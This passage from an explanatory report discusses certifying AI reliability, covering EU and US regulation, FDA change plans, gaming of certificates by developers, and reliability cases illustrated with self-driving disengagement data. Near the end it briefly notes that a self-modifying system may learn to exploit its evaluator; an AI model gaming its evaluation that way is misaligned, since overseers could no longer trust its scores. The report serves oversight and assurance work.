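The timetable has also changed. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026),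 from the trustworthy-AI research project THEMIS 5.0, gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which new rules apply. Providers should take their deadlines from the amended Act, since the proposal was not the final text.

Certification under such a law may take the form of a long checklist rather than one number with a confidence level. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, draws on 38 regulations and standards to propose a scheme with more than 230 objectives and about 250 ways to meet them. Some are measurements, such as accuracy under simulated camera noise, but many concern documents and procedures. A checklist like this can catch problems that a failure rate would miss, such as users being unable to understand the system's answers. But a company can also meet every objective on paper without anyone learning how often the system fails.

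The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft that the agency opened for comment from August 7 to October 6. In its four-stage process, an organization states its objectives, designs and runs tests suited to them, and questions the resulting evidence. Because the organization sets the objectives, it also has to decide for itself how much failure to accept.

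Medical devices are an exception to this voluntary approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of them before sale, and a 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the product. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each one brings. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking for permission again. This addresses a practical problem with certifying AI models, since providers update them much faster than regulators can review them.

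### Endpoints with no fixed domain

A certificate for a ticket sorter can list the requests it covers. Such a list is hard to write for a general-purpose assistant, which receives homework questions, legal problems and requests for code, and whose users may later ask for something new. The same difficulty led Rabanser and colleagues to doubt that anyone can yet define a failure rate for agents. An average failure rate over all traffic would not help a particular customer either, because that customer's requests may fail far more often.

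Certifying each use of a model, rather than the model itself, answers this objection. The ticket company knows its prompt, its queues and its customers, so it can certify its own endpoint even though other people use the same model for different tasks. The provider can help by keeping model versions fixed and announcing changes. No amount of testing can certify the overall reliability of an open-ended assistant while its range of uses stays undefined. Its provider could still certify narrower properties, for example that the code around an agent blocks refunds above $100.

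### Gaming and false assurance

Once a certificate has commercial value, companies have a reason to get one as easily as possible. A developer can repeat a test until the endpoint passes by chance, or define the domain so narrowly that it excludes hard requests. If handing a ticket to a person does not count as a failure, an endpoint can pass by handing over nearly everything. Cohorte's advertising for TrustGate shows how an honest estimate can come to be described as a mathematical proof even when nobody cheats.

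Several rules would make a certificate harder to game. An independent tester could draw the sample, the developer could register each test before running it, and the certificate could list failed attempts and limit the share of requests that the endpoint hands over. These rules would also make the certificate more expensive, so they make more sense for a medical system than for a ticket sorter.

Even if everyone is honest, the probability that a certified endpoint is good depends on which endpoints apply. Suppose 500 endpoints with failure rates just above 8% take the ticket company's test. Each has about a 4% chance of passing, so about 20 will pass by luck. If only 20 good endpoints apply and all of them pass, about half of the certificates will belong to endpoints that miss the threshold, although every test had 95% confidence. Retesting certified endpoints after release would expose most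 of the clearly bad ones, but detecting those just above the threshold would take much larger samples.

These objections are a reason to keep checking models after they are certified. They don't make benchmark scores preferable, because developers can game those scores in the same ways and the scores often come without stated conditions.

### Reliability cases that expire

Pan and colleagues propose the reliability case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is reliable enough for a particular use. It falls between a bare score and a formal certificate. It covers the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests, monitoring, and the limits of the evidence. It also lists events that would make the evidence out of date, called refresh triggers.

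They fill in an example using California's records of self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. The analysis assumes that each company's expected number of disengagements per month is

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where t is the month, α sets the starting rate and β shows whether the rate is rising or falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
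|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Its rate seemed to be falling slightly, but no longer did once Pan and colleagues accounted for monthly counts that varied about twice as much as the simplest model predicts. They conclude that Cruise and Pony AI had evidence of improvement, while Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress. They also note limits of the data, including that a disengagement is not a crash and that a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

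No one would call this a guarantee, but it supports a decision and makes its own weaknesses easy to find. For the ticket company, a reliability case could contain the certificate as its main piece of evidence, along with the reasoning about spam checks and a list of triggers:

| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| It wants to edit the prompt or adopt a new model version | Tests the new configuration on 1,000 fresh tickets before switching |
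| Repeated test tickets show that the endpoint's answers have changed | Labels a fresh sample to see whether the failure rate has changed |
| It launches a product or adds a queue | Sends the affected tickets to staff until a labelled sample covers them |
| The monitor of the failure rate raises an alarm | Returns all sorting to staff until it finds the cause |
| Three months pass | Labels a new random sample and renews the certificate |

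The first row works like a small version of the FDA's change plans. The company decides in advance what an update has to pass, so nobody can relax the standard when a tempting new model comes out.

Systems that modify themselves need the same treatment more often. Pan and colleagues would treat each change that such a system keeps as a repair to a machine. Engineers would give the new version its own number, test it independently and compare failures before and after. A higher score is not enough, because the system may have learned to exploit its evaluator. People should still confirm changes with serious consequences. In general, they advise writing the reliability case before giving a system more autonomy, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have proved effective in use.

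The company that writes a reliability case usually wants to conclude that the system is reliable enough, and it may choose its own threshold. The two-stage scheme was designed to avoid this weakness. The weakness is acceptable for ticket sorting, because the company bears most of the harm from its mistakes and can correct them quickly. For emergency calls or brakes, the risk falls on other people, so a public authority should set the threshold and someone independent should draw the sample. This holds even if the threshold has to apply to the whole system because nobody can demonstrate it for the model alone.
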